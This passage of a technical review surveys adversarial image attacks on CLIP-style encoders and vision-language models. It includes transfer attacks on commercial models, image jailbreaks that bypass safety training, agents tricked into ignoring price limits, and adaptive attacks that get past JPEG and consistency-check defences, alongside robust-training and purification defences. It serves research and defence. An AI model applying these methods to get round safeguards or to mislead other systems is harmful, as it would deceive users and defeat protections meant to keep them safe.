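When the attacker did not have the target's weights, success depended on the target's architecture. Hubs made on other models came first for about 76% of queries in ImageBind and an OpenCLIP vision transformer, but for under 1% in the two models based on a ResNet-50. The commercial database company Pinecone offers an image search example that uses its own variant of CLIP. Hubs made on a public encoder came first there for 7.5% of bird queries and in the top five for 31.7%. A randomly chosen picture in a collection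 of 200 would come first for 0.5% of queries and in the top five for 2.5%.

Querybank normalisation, a remedy for natural hubs, lowers the score of any picture that matches too many typical queries. It reduced the share of queries for which the general hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero, but hubs aimed at a cluster still ranked first for 95.3% of their targets. Few typical queries concern any one narrow topic, so such a hub doesn't match enough of them to have its score lowered.

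### Inflated quality scores

CLIPScore rates how well a picture fits a text by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Researchers use it to judge image generators, and LAION used the same kind of score to decide which image-text pairs to keep in its datasets. An attacker who raises the score can make a picture that doesn't fit the text look like a good match.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, raised a picture's score for several texts at once. If sᵢ is its similarity to text i, they minimised

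L = −mean(sᵢ) + α·Var(sᵢ) + β·P,

where P penalises pixel values outside a chosen range and α and β are weights. The variance term stops the picture from matching a few of the texts very well and the rest badly.

They started from a picture of sunflowers and used the titles and artists of ten famous artworks as texts. The average score reached about 0.66, while even well-matched pairs rarely score above 0.3. Chen and colleagues report average improvements of 42.7% on the artworks and 27.3% on ImageNet classes. These percentages are hard to interpret, since going from 0.3 to 0.66 would be a 120% improvement. They may be differences on the 0-to-1 scale. The attack didn't limit how much each pixel could change, so it isn't comparable with attacks that allow only small changes.

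Converting the altered pictures to greyscale lowered their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. A detector based on this difference was 91% accurate. That figure is probably too high, because the team tuned the detector's thresholds on the same pictures they used to test it. They argue that avoiding detection would make the attack harder, but they didn't test an attack that also optimised the greyscale version.

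### Image generators

The original Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps, each guided by CLIP's text vectors. It doesn't use a picture from the user, so an altered picture can't affect the result. Altered pictures are a risk for generators that take an image embedding as input, such as BindDiffusion, which generated the attacker's target from most of the adversarial illusions described earlier.

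Errors can also spread when a system converts pictures to text and back. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used UniDiffuser to generate a picture of an American football player in the style of Van Gogh. After they altered the picture slightly, UniDiffuser described it as an astronaut riding a horse. Anything generated from that description would repeat the mistake.

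### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model turns each token of text into a vector and processes the sequence of vectors. LLaVA, a widely copied open VLM, puts pictures into the same form:

1. CLIP's ViT-L/14 turns a 224-pixel-square picture into 256 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Its weights stay frozen.
2. A small network called the projection, or connector, converts each patch vector to the length of the language model's token vectors. In the first LLaVA this was a single matrix, so patch vector zₚ became W zₚ.
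3. The language model receives these 256 vectors along with the tokens of the user's question and writes its answer word by word.

Developers often train the connector first, then the connector and the language model together. The language model never receives the pixels, so it can't check the vectors against the picture. It can only detect mismatches among the vectors or between them and the question.

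LLaVA uses CLIP's patch vectors, so an attack that moves CLIP's single embedding affects LLaVA only as a side effect. Tests on DenseCLIP showed that this effect can be small.

### Attacks computed on public encoders

Zhao and colleagues ran the first large test of whether attacks on public encoders affect complete VLMs. Their method, AttackVLM, assigned each ImageNet photograph a random COCO caption as its target and altered the photograph within a perturbation budget of 8/255. One version moved the photograph's embedding towards the caption's embedding. The other generated an image from the caption with Stable Diffusion and moved the photograph's embedding towards that image's embedding.

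They then asked six VLMs what was in each altered picture. The table shows the average similarity between the answers and the target captions, measured with CLIP's text encoders. For the last column, the attacker also queried the VLM itself to improve the picture.

| Model | Parameters | Unaltered | Caption as target | Drawing as target | Drawing, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.2 billion | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
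| UniDiffuser | 1.4 billion | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 1.7 billion | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.7 billion | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 13.3 billion | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.1 billion | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Attacks that relied on transfer alone had almost no effect on LLaVA, but attacks aimed at the drawing had a large effect on BLIP. The caption results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical for every text encoder in the paper's table, so one set is probably a copying error.

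An attacker can choose the target in words, but aiming at a drawing of the caption worked better against other models than aiming at the caption itself. The caption had looked like the better target on the substitute encoders. On CLIP ViT-B/32, aiming at the caption raised the image's similarity to it to 0.570, while aiming at the drawing raised that similarity to 0.302. The drawing's own similarity to the caption was 0.313. Zhao and colleagues attribute the caption's poor transfer to overfitting. The modality gap is a likely reason, because no ordinary picture lies as close to a caption as 0.570, and other models may not treat such an unusual embedding as the attacker expects.

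*Chain of Attack* (2024) found that larger VLMs resisted transfer attacks better, and that causing a wrong answer was much easier than causing the specific answer the attacker wanted. Size doesn't fully explain the resistance, since MiniGPT-4 was larger than LLaVA but its output moved further towards the attacker's target.

### Results on closed commercial models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, made such attacks work on commercial VLMs. Their method, M-Attack, also aims at a target picture, but it repeatedly matches random crops of the altered picture instead of the whole, averaging over three public CLIP encoders. Matching whole pictures gave higher similarity on those encoders but usually failed on the commercial models, so a better score on the substitutes again meant worse transfer.

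To measure success, the team had the commercial model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as a success. They also checked the descriptions for keywords that people had assigned to the target. These are the results for 100 pictures with a budget of 16/255:

| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | All keywords |
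|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |

The attack usually got something from the target into GPT-4o's description but rarely the whole scene. With a budget of 4/255, its success rate on GPT-4o fell to 26%. Models that reason before answering were about as easy to fool as the others. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning models reason only in text and share image components with the ordinary versions.

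A stricter threshold changes the results dramatically. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) required a similarity of 0.8 and compared M-Attack with its own method, PRAF-Attack:

| Model | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
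| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

M-Attack was about a tenth as successful on GPT-5.4 as on GPT-4o, but newer attacks have recovered some of the loss. Both Claude models were easier to fool than GPT-5.4, so Claude's earlier advantage doesn't appear here.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports the most recent results. Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Sol and Terra), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack. The average similarity to the target was 0.542, about the same as M-Attack's 0.537 on GPT-4o, where only 22.4% of M-Attack's attempts passed a similarity threshold of 0.8. If the two similarity scales are comparable, the 66.7% must be based on a much looser threshold,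 and many of the successes are probably partial.

Studies can also report very different success rates for the same attack. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used a single CLIP model to make perturbations that work on many pictures, and reported success rates of 80% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o. These figures evidently include answers that named both the real object and the target, which made up 38% of GPT-4o's answers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) measured the same method at 15.0% on GPT-4o. Its own method, also with one perturbation per target, reached 61.7% on pictures not used to compute the perturbation.

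The developers of leading closed models mostly don't disclose their image encoders, so these results can't show that the models contain CLIP. Attackers still use CLIP as a substitute for the undisclosed encoders. All seven attacks in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), whose targets include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, use OpenAI's 2021 CLIP model ViT-B/32. However, PRAF-Attack also uses an encoder trained without text, and matching one picture to another doesn't need a text encoder. The results are therefore better evidence that image encoders learn similar features than that the shared image-text space makes the models vulnerable.

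### Agents that act on pictures

An agent uses a VLM to decide what to do next, such as which button to click on a web page. A false description can then lead to a false action. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studied altered pictures that make agents ignore a limit on price, and tested the attack on four image encoders:

| Image encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82% |
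| EVA-CLIP-8B | 52% |
| SigLIP So400m | 45% |
| InternViT-6B | 39% |

The large drop for SigLIP suggests that the attack depends on details of CLIP's embeddings, not just on contrastive training with captions. The paper calls this test preliminary and rounds its figures.

The choice of substitutes also affected the success rate. Against GPT-4o, perturbations computed on either of two open VLMs alone succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, and those computed on both succeeded 41% of the time. Adding two more VLMs raised this only to 45%. The paper attributes the small gain to the first two models already capturing most of what CLIP-based models have in common.

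### Pictures optimised on whole VLMs

An attacker with a VLM's weights can also compute gradients through the whole system, from the words of the answer back to the pixels. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested over 40 open VLMs to see whether images that bypass one model's safety training also work on other models.

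The pictures always worked on the VLM used to compute them but almost never on any other, even when the two VLMs had the same image encoder or the same language model. A picture optimised on eight VLMs at once worked on all eight, but not on a ninth.

The exceptions were nearly identical VLMs. The team started several from the same weights and trained some on additional data. The attacked model scored about 87.5%, and the others rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the same scale. Transfer also weakened as a single VLM continued training. An attack built on eight very similar VLMs worked almost as well on the target as on those eight, unless the target's connector had been through a separate first stage of training.

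Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim such transfer is impossible, only that serious efforts mostly failed to achieve it.

### When transfer fails

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its representations, the vectors it computes internally. Two models can give the same answers while using different internal coordinates, so a change to the internal vectors that works as an attack on one model may not work on the other.

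Suppose a model computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for input x and w is a vector of output weights. A second model uses the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects their outputs equally. But adding δ to the internal vector changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ.

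If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first model also affects the second, but the average size of that effect is only about √(2/(πH)) times the original. For H = 4,096 that is 1.2%, and half of the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that attacking a VLM with a picture is effectively an attack on representations, because the picture reaches the language model only as vectors from the connector. They compared VLMs on 100 ordinary pictures and found that no two VLMs had similar vectors after the connector. When they optimised those vectors directly, instead of a picture, the attack transferred to other VLMs. This suggests that the connector is the main obstacle to transfer. The vector attack isn't practical against a closed system, which accepts pictures but not vectors.

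That distinction alone doesn't explain which attacks transfer, because M-Attack's pictures also pass through an encoder and possibly a connector, yet they transfer. The more important difference is what the attacker optimised. M-Attack makes a picture resemble another picture in the embeddings of three public encoders, and AttackVLM's more successful version does the same with one. Every VLM has to recognise what pictures show, so a change that makes one encoder represent a picture as a dog may have the same effect on another encoder, and this is more likely if the change already works on several. Optimising through a whole VLM can instead exploit the way one connector feeds one language model, and there is no reason to expect other VLMs to share that.

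The two groups also measured different things. M-Attack succeeded if the description was somewhat similar to the target, and it needed a new perturbation for each picture. Schaeffer and colleagues required one picture to change the answers to many different requests, in a way that training had discouraged. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a VLM will misdescribe a picture, and M-Attack's 95% is weak evidence about whether an attacker can control everything the model does. None of these studies tried both kinds of attack on the same VLMs with the same measure of success.

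A company that fine-tunes an open VLM is more vulnerable than these averages suggest. Attackers can download the original model, which may be similar enough to the fine-tuned one for even a whole-VLM attack to partly transfer.

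## Defences and what they cost, 2022 to 2026

A defender can retrain the encoder so that small perturbations no longer change a picture's embedding much, or process each picture before encoding it. Retraining lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Processing takes less compute, but much of its reported success comes from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the defence.

### Training on perturbed pictures

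Adversarial training is the standard defence for image classifiers. Each step uses projected gradient descent to search for the perturbation within the budget ε that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Ordinary adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot classification. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) attributes the damage to the loss of alignment between images and text.

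Mao and colleagues kept text in the training loop. Their method, TeCoA, which they introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), fine-tunes the image encoder φ on labelled pictures and uses CLIP's embeddings of the class descriptions as the classifier. For a perturbed picture z with the correct class y, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), tₖ)) ],

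where tₖ is the text embedding of class k. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, print the formula in this form, without a temperature. The actual training presumably used one, to avoid a nearly flat softmax.

Mao and colleagues reported that TeCoA raised robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked pictures) by an average of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They trained with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, and *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objected that TeCoA had been shown to work only against extremely small perturbations. Part of the weakness came from the training settings. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA originally used two steps to search for each perturbation, and that Schlarmann and colleagues got better results with ten.

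### Staying close to the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues identified two problems with TeCoA's loss. It uses only the texts of the training classes, so the encoder can change in ways that worsen its match with every other text. The loss also doesn't depend on the length of the embedding. Doubling an image's vector leaves all its cosine similarities unchanged, but a VLM's connector multiplies the unnormalized vector by its own weights, so its output would change.

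Their method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It minimises

L = max ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖², over all z within ε of x,

where φ_orig is the original encoder, which stays frozen, and x is the clean picture. The search for z finds the perturbation that moves the new embedding furthest from the original one, and training pulls it back. Since the clean picture is itself within the budget, its new embedding must also stay close to the old one.

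Schlarmann and colleagues proved that keeping an attacked image's embedding close to the original protects its similarity to every text. If the original vector has length ℓ and the embedding moves a distance d from it, the cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/ℓ, so a move of 1% of the vector's length changes a similarity by at most 0.02. Because an attack can raise one caption's similarity while lowering another's, the bound guarantees that a lead of 0.05 between two captions survives only if the embedding moves by less than 1.25% of the vector's length. Training doesn't keep the movement that small for every picture, so the proof explains the training objective but doesn't guarantee that the finished encoder resists attacks.

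The team fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with both methods, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The table shows average accuracy on 13 datasets that the fine-tuning didn't use, and clean accuracy on ImageNet:

| Encoder | Training ε | Clean | Attacked, ε = 2/255 | Attacked, ε = 4/255 | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.9% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 80.2% |
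| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 74.2% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 75.2% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 70.4% |

On average, FARE loses 6 or 12 points of clean accuracy, depending on the budget, and TeCoA loses 13 or 19. TeCoA scores higher than FARE on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's labels. Some datasets show much larger losses than the average. On EuroSAT's satellite images, clean accuracy falls from 62.6% to between 18% and 26% for all four robust encoders.

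FARE's small lead over TeCoA at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class test, and isn't evidence of better robustness. The FARE encoder scored 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% on attacked ones, which is no better than chance. It may have given the same answer almost every time, in which case attacks would have little effect on its score. Without PCAM, FARE and TeCoA are level at about 31%. FARE's advantage is that it achieves this robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

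The training consisted of two passes through ImageNet, with ten attack steps for each image, and took about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP's original training needed.

### Swapping the encoder in a finished VLM

A VLM's connector and language model are trained on the vectors of one particular encoder. If a robust encoder gives nearly the same vectors for ordinary pictures, it can replace the original without any retraining. This is the main practical argument for FARE, but the loss constrains only CLIP's single image embedding. LLaVA uses the patch vectors instead, so experiments are needed to show whether those stay usable.

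FARE and TeCoA made LLaVA's captions better under attack but worse on clean pictures. When the encoder was trained at 4/255, LLaVA's caption score (CIDEr) on clean COCO pictures fell from 115.5 to 102.4 with FARE and to 88.3 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA scored 3.1 with the original encoder, 40.9 with FARE and 35.3 with TeCoA. Its score on POPE, which tests for hallucination by asking whether an object is in a picture, also fell, from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA.

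Schlarmann and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can make LLaVA output an exact sentence. They tried six target sentences on 25 pictures each and ran every attack for 10,000 steps, because attacks with 500 steps succeeded much less often. With the original encoder, all 150 attacks succeeded at a budget of 2/255. With an encoder trained by either method at 4/255, none succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255.

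The paper's abstract goes beyond the evidence in concluding that hidden attacks of this kind "are no longer possible" with the new encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that targeted attacks on LLaVA with a FARE encoder largely succeeded again at 8/255.

### Making the text encoder robust

TeCoA and FARE leave the text encoder as it is, and a changed character in a caption or prompt can move its embedding too. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied FARE's objective to text. Their method, LEAF, minimises

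L = max ‖f(S′) − f_orig(S)‖², over all S′ within k character changes of S,

where f is the text encoder and S the original sentence. Inserting, deleting or replacing one character counts as one change.

Text has no gradient to follow from one character to the next, so LEAF searches by trial. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that raises the loss most. This takes about 3 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences. Charmer, a more thorough attack, takes 118 seconds in its stronger setting, and training with it makes the encoder only 0.4 points more robust than training with LEAF.

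Changing one character can also turn one word into another, and an encoder that learned to ignore such changes would fail to distinguish words with different meanings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore excluded changes that create new English words. Without this rule, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, although the image encoder hadn't changed.

On AG-News, a news topic classification task, LEAF raised accuracy under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. The attack, Charmer, was run against the defended encoder. Training on random one-character changes, without searching for harmful ones, added 9.9 points, about half of the gain. In image-text retrieval with two changed characters, LEAF's recall was on average 10 points higher than ordinary CLIP's.

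LEAF's image accuracy depends on the image encoder paired with it, and only models with robust image and text encoders resisted attacks on both images and text. LEAF measures its attack budget in characters, so its results don't cover attacks such as Co-Attack that replace a whole word.

### Beyond a single class description

Most methods after TeCoA try to keep more of CLIP's original behaviour. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), PMG-AFT adds a term that matches the original model's predictions, and AdvFLYP trains on web image-text pairs while matching both predictions and embeddings. That paper's method, TRAG, uses the original text encoder's response to adjust how far each picture's representation may drift.

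Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, instead use text to guide the image encoder's attention. They report that their two versions improve robust accuracy by 9.58% and 11.95% over earlier methods across 16 datasets. The first version, TGA-ZSR, was originally trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* found that the same setup did worse when trained on ImageNet.

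Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, questioned the attacks used in training. Methods like TeCoA perturb a picture to make it less similar to one sentence, such as "A photo of a dog". The team made such perturbations for six animal classes. Every perturbation lowered the picture's similarity to the original sentence, but only 64.8% lowered its similarity to a set of detailed descriptions written by a language model, and only 28.6% lowered similarity when crops of the picture were compared with those descriptions.

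These figures count the cases where the similarity fell, not the cases where CLIP gave a wrong answer. The attacker also hadn't optimised for crops or detailed descriptions, so the test doesn't show that either is hard to attack. It does show that a template-based attack can be a poor choice for adversarial training, because the encoder can become more robust to attacks that use one phrasing than to attacks on the class in general.

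Zhang and colleagues' method, SAFT, has a language or vision-language model write many descriptions of each class and discards those that stray from the class's meaning. It then perturbs training images to lower their average similarity to the remaining descriptions, and trains the model to match the perturbed images to those same descriptions. They report at least 3.85% higher robust accuracy on average than earlier methods, and the second-best clean accuracy on the 15 datasets not used in training. The criticism applies mainly to TeCoA's successors, since FARE attacks the image embedding directly and uses no template.

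### Robust pretraining at scale

FARE starts from a trained encoder that has no robustness and requires the new encoder to stay close to it. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust the new encoder can become. They tested AdvXL encoders, which were trained from the start on perturbed images from web-scale image-text data. AdvXL-G, unlike AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, then received further adversarial training on ImageNet. These encoders don't produce CLIP's vectors, so the team trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with them.

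The table shows the average caption score on COCO and Flickr30k. The ensemble attack in the last column tries several correct captions as targets, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the pictures where it failed. Sim-CLIP also fine-tunes CLIP while keeping its embeddings close to the originals.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 8/255, ensemble attack |
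|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 56.2 | 34.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 100.0 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 44.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the fairest model to compare with FARE, because both are ViT-L/14 models. It lost much less performance on clean pictures and scored about three times as high as FARE under the ensemble attack. In question answering, average accuracy under that attack was 25.9% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 14.2% with FARE. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H lost almost no captioning performance on clean pictures, but even its score fell by more than half under the ensemble attack.

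Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial pretraining on both images and text is the critical factor, and that scale alone isn't enough. Their comparison can't separate the effect of text from that of scale, because the one encoder trained without text, the ViT-B/16, was also smaller and was trained on far less data. The comparison does show that dropping the requirement to match CLIP's embeddings isn't enough by itself, since the ViT-B/16 did worse than FARE in every column. The additional ImageNet training seems to hurt, because AdvXL-G scored below AdvXLCLIP-L throughout.

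Adversarial training of the VLM itself helped only when the VLM had a robust encoder. With the original CLIP, it cut the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under the ensemble attack at zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the ensemble result from 41.6 to 43.5 for captions and from 25.9% to 30.2% for questions, while the clean caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1. The encoder's weights had to stay frozen during this stage, because updating them too lowered the caption score under the ensemble attack to 35.1.

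### Attackers who know about the defence

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on how often a model would withstand the best possible perturbation, because an attack may fail by searching badly. For example, Malik and colleagues measured FARE's caption score at 8/255 as 39.0 with one attack and 13.0 with another.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters even more. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with a FARE encoder (trained at 2/255) on pictures perturbed at a budget of 4/255. When they computed the perturbations against LLaVA with the original CLIP, the caption score was 115.5, about the same as without an attack. The score fell to 31.0 under an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account by computing the perturbations against the FARE version itself. An attacker can do this after downloading the published defence.

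Tests of retrained encoders usually include attacks computed on the new weights, because gradients are as easy to compute through these as through the old ones. Defences that process the image before it reaches the encoder need a separate test, because an ordinary attack is computed on the encoder alone and doesn't account for the processing.

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and many adversarial perturbations consist of such detail. "Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings" tested this defence on images altered with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Compressing the images before encoding them reduced the share classified as the attacker's target from 100% to 5% for ImageBind and 27% for AudioCLIP. When the attack's objective included an approximation of JPEG, the share after compression rose to 88% for ImageBind and 94% for AudioCLIP.

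Compression still weakened the attack. On ImageBind, ordinary illusions had an average similarity to the target of 0.77 before compression, while the adapted ones had 0.40 after it. A similarity of 0.40 is enough to mislead classification but, as the team had found with its query attack, often too low to mislead image generation.

A consistency check flips, blurs or compresses copies of a picture and compares their embeddings with the original's, to find pictures whose embeddings change unusually much. For ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for ordinary photographs and 0.37 for illusions, a difference that is easy to detect. For illusions adapted to JPEG it was 0.78, and the values overlapped with those of ordinary photographs, even though these illusions hadn't been optimised against the check. A threshold could still catch some of them, but it would also reject some ordinary photographs.

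### Purification, noise and counterattacks

Purification rebuilds the picture with a generative model of natural images, in the hope that the reconstruction leaves out the perturbation. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it with some randomness. They made ten reconstructions of each picture, ran the rest of the system on each, and took a majority vote of the results.

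They tested purification on ImageBind illusions with the image generator BindDiffusion. Without a defence, 62% of the generated pictures showed the attacker's target. With purification, none did, and 43% showed the original object, compared with 22% when a single reconstruction was used instead of a vote. For unaltered photographs, purification raised the share showing the original object from 42% to 46%.

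The near-zero attack success is less impressive because plain JPEG compression also reduced the attacker's success to zero in the same test, and adapted illusions are known to get past JPEG. Purification's advantage over JPEG in this test was that it recovered the original object in 43% of cases instead of 25%.

Akbarian and colleagues tested an attacker who computes gradients through the VAE, although the paper says elsewhere that its attackers can't do this. After 3,000 steps, most attacks had a similarity to the target below 0.19. The paper's threshold for success, 0.8, is far too high, because successful attacks on the undefended system averaged 0.52. But 0.19 is well below that average too, so this attack did fail.

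It is less clear why the attack failed. The paper attributes the failure to the VAE disrupting the gradient. If so, effective perturbations may exist that the search missed, and an attacker could look for them with an approximate gradient, as with JPEG, or by querying the system. The paper reports neither test. Purification has therefore passed one adaptive test, which most defences of this kind have not, but it has not passed a demanding series of them.

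The VAE took 0.3 seconds, less than 2% of the system's running time. The system presumably spent most of its running time generating pictures, so the VAE's share would be much larger in a search engine that only encodes them.

An even simpler defence is to add random noise to each picture before the model receives it. Malik and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. Performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of robust encoders, with little loss on clean pictures. Noise moves the embedding of an attacked picture much further than that of an ordinary one, and mostly back towards the embedding of the clean version. The average similarity between the attacked and clean embeddings rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

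Malik and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew that the system adds noise and averaged the objective over many noisy copies. The defence still helped, but they say this result doesn't extend to an attacker with full knowledge who adapts to the defence. They recommend noise only as a practical measure against attackers without that knowledge. Adding a warning to the text prompt that the picture might be manipulated made almost no difference with the original encoder.

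*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes test-time counterattacks, in which the defender uses CLIP to compute a second perturbation that counteracts the attacker's. This needs no retraining, but it adds computation for every image. An attacker with CLIP's public weights can also simulate the counterattack and plan for it. A high success rate against perturbations made for undefended CLIP would therefore be weak evidence that the method works against attackers who expect it.

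### What a limit on each pixel leaves out

Robust accuracies for image encoders are all measured at a stated ε, and they fall quickly as ε grows. TeCoA trained at ε = 2/255 scored 43.6% on pictures attacked at 2/255 and 27.0% at 4/255. M-Attack's main results on commercial VLMs used 16/255, four times the largest ε at which Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE.

Raising ε indefinitely isn't a solution, because a limit on each pixel is a poor measure of how much a picture has changed. The illusion paper gives examples in which a larger change left a picture looking the same and a smaller one made it show something else. An encoder that ignored every change up to the larger size would miss real differences in content.

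These tests do not cover visible changes. A handwritten note or coloured patch covers a small part of the scene but can change pixels there by 200 levels or more. FARE's objective may even preserve the mistake caused by a note. If a clean training picture shows an apple with a note saying "iPod", FARE trains the model to match the original CLIP's embedding of that picture, which already leans towards "iPod". Attacks that use writing or backdoors need separate defences.
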